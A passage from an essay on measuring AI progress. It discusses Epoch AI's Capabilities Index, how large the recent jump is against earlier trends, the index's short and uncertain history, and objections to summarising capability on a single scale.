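At Epoch's own earlier rate of 8 points a year, the jump equals about seven months of progress. Both estimates are closer to GPT-2's 1.6-year lead on the Penn Treebank than to the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial. As in 2018, a new method produced a lead over the old trend, but this time a faster trend followed, and it continues into 2026 in Epoch's figures.

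The ECI can't show whether progress was even faster in the pretraining years. Its scores go back only to December 2021, eleven months after DeBERTa passed SuperGLUE's human baseline, and Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Extending the index further back would require models that were tested on both the older and the newer benchmarks, and the fine-tuned systems of 2019 rarely were.

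The scale itself is also open to objections. Epoch AI concedes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, its post about the method, that a single number for capability is over-simplified. The data give some support for using one, since Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Models that rank high on one test usually rank high on another, but with many exceptions. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points to tests that are trivial for people and hard for models. Such tests can't be placed sensibly on a single scale of difficulty once people are included, so the proposed alternative gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

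The essay *General capability* raises a problem that bears more directly on the acceleration, which is that the size of a step on the index depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Similarly, the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. Developers and researchers also write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If they wrote more mathematics and coding tests just as reasoning models became good at those subjects, the index could rise faster without an equal gain in other abilities. The agreement with METR's measure makes this less likely to explain the whole acceleration, but METR's tasks are also mostly software work.
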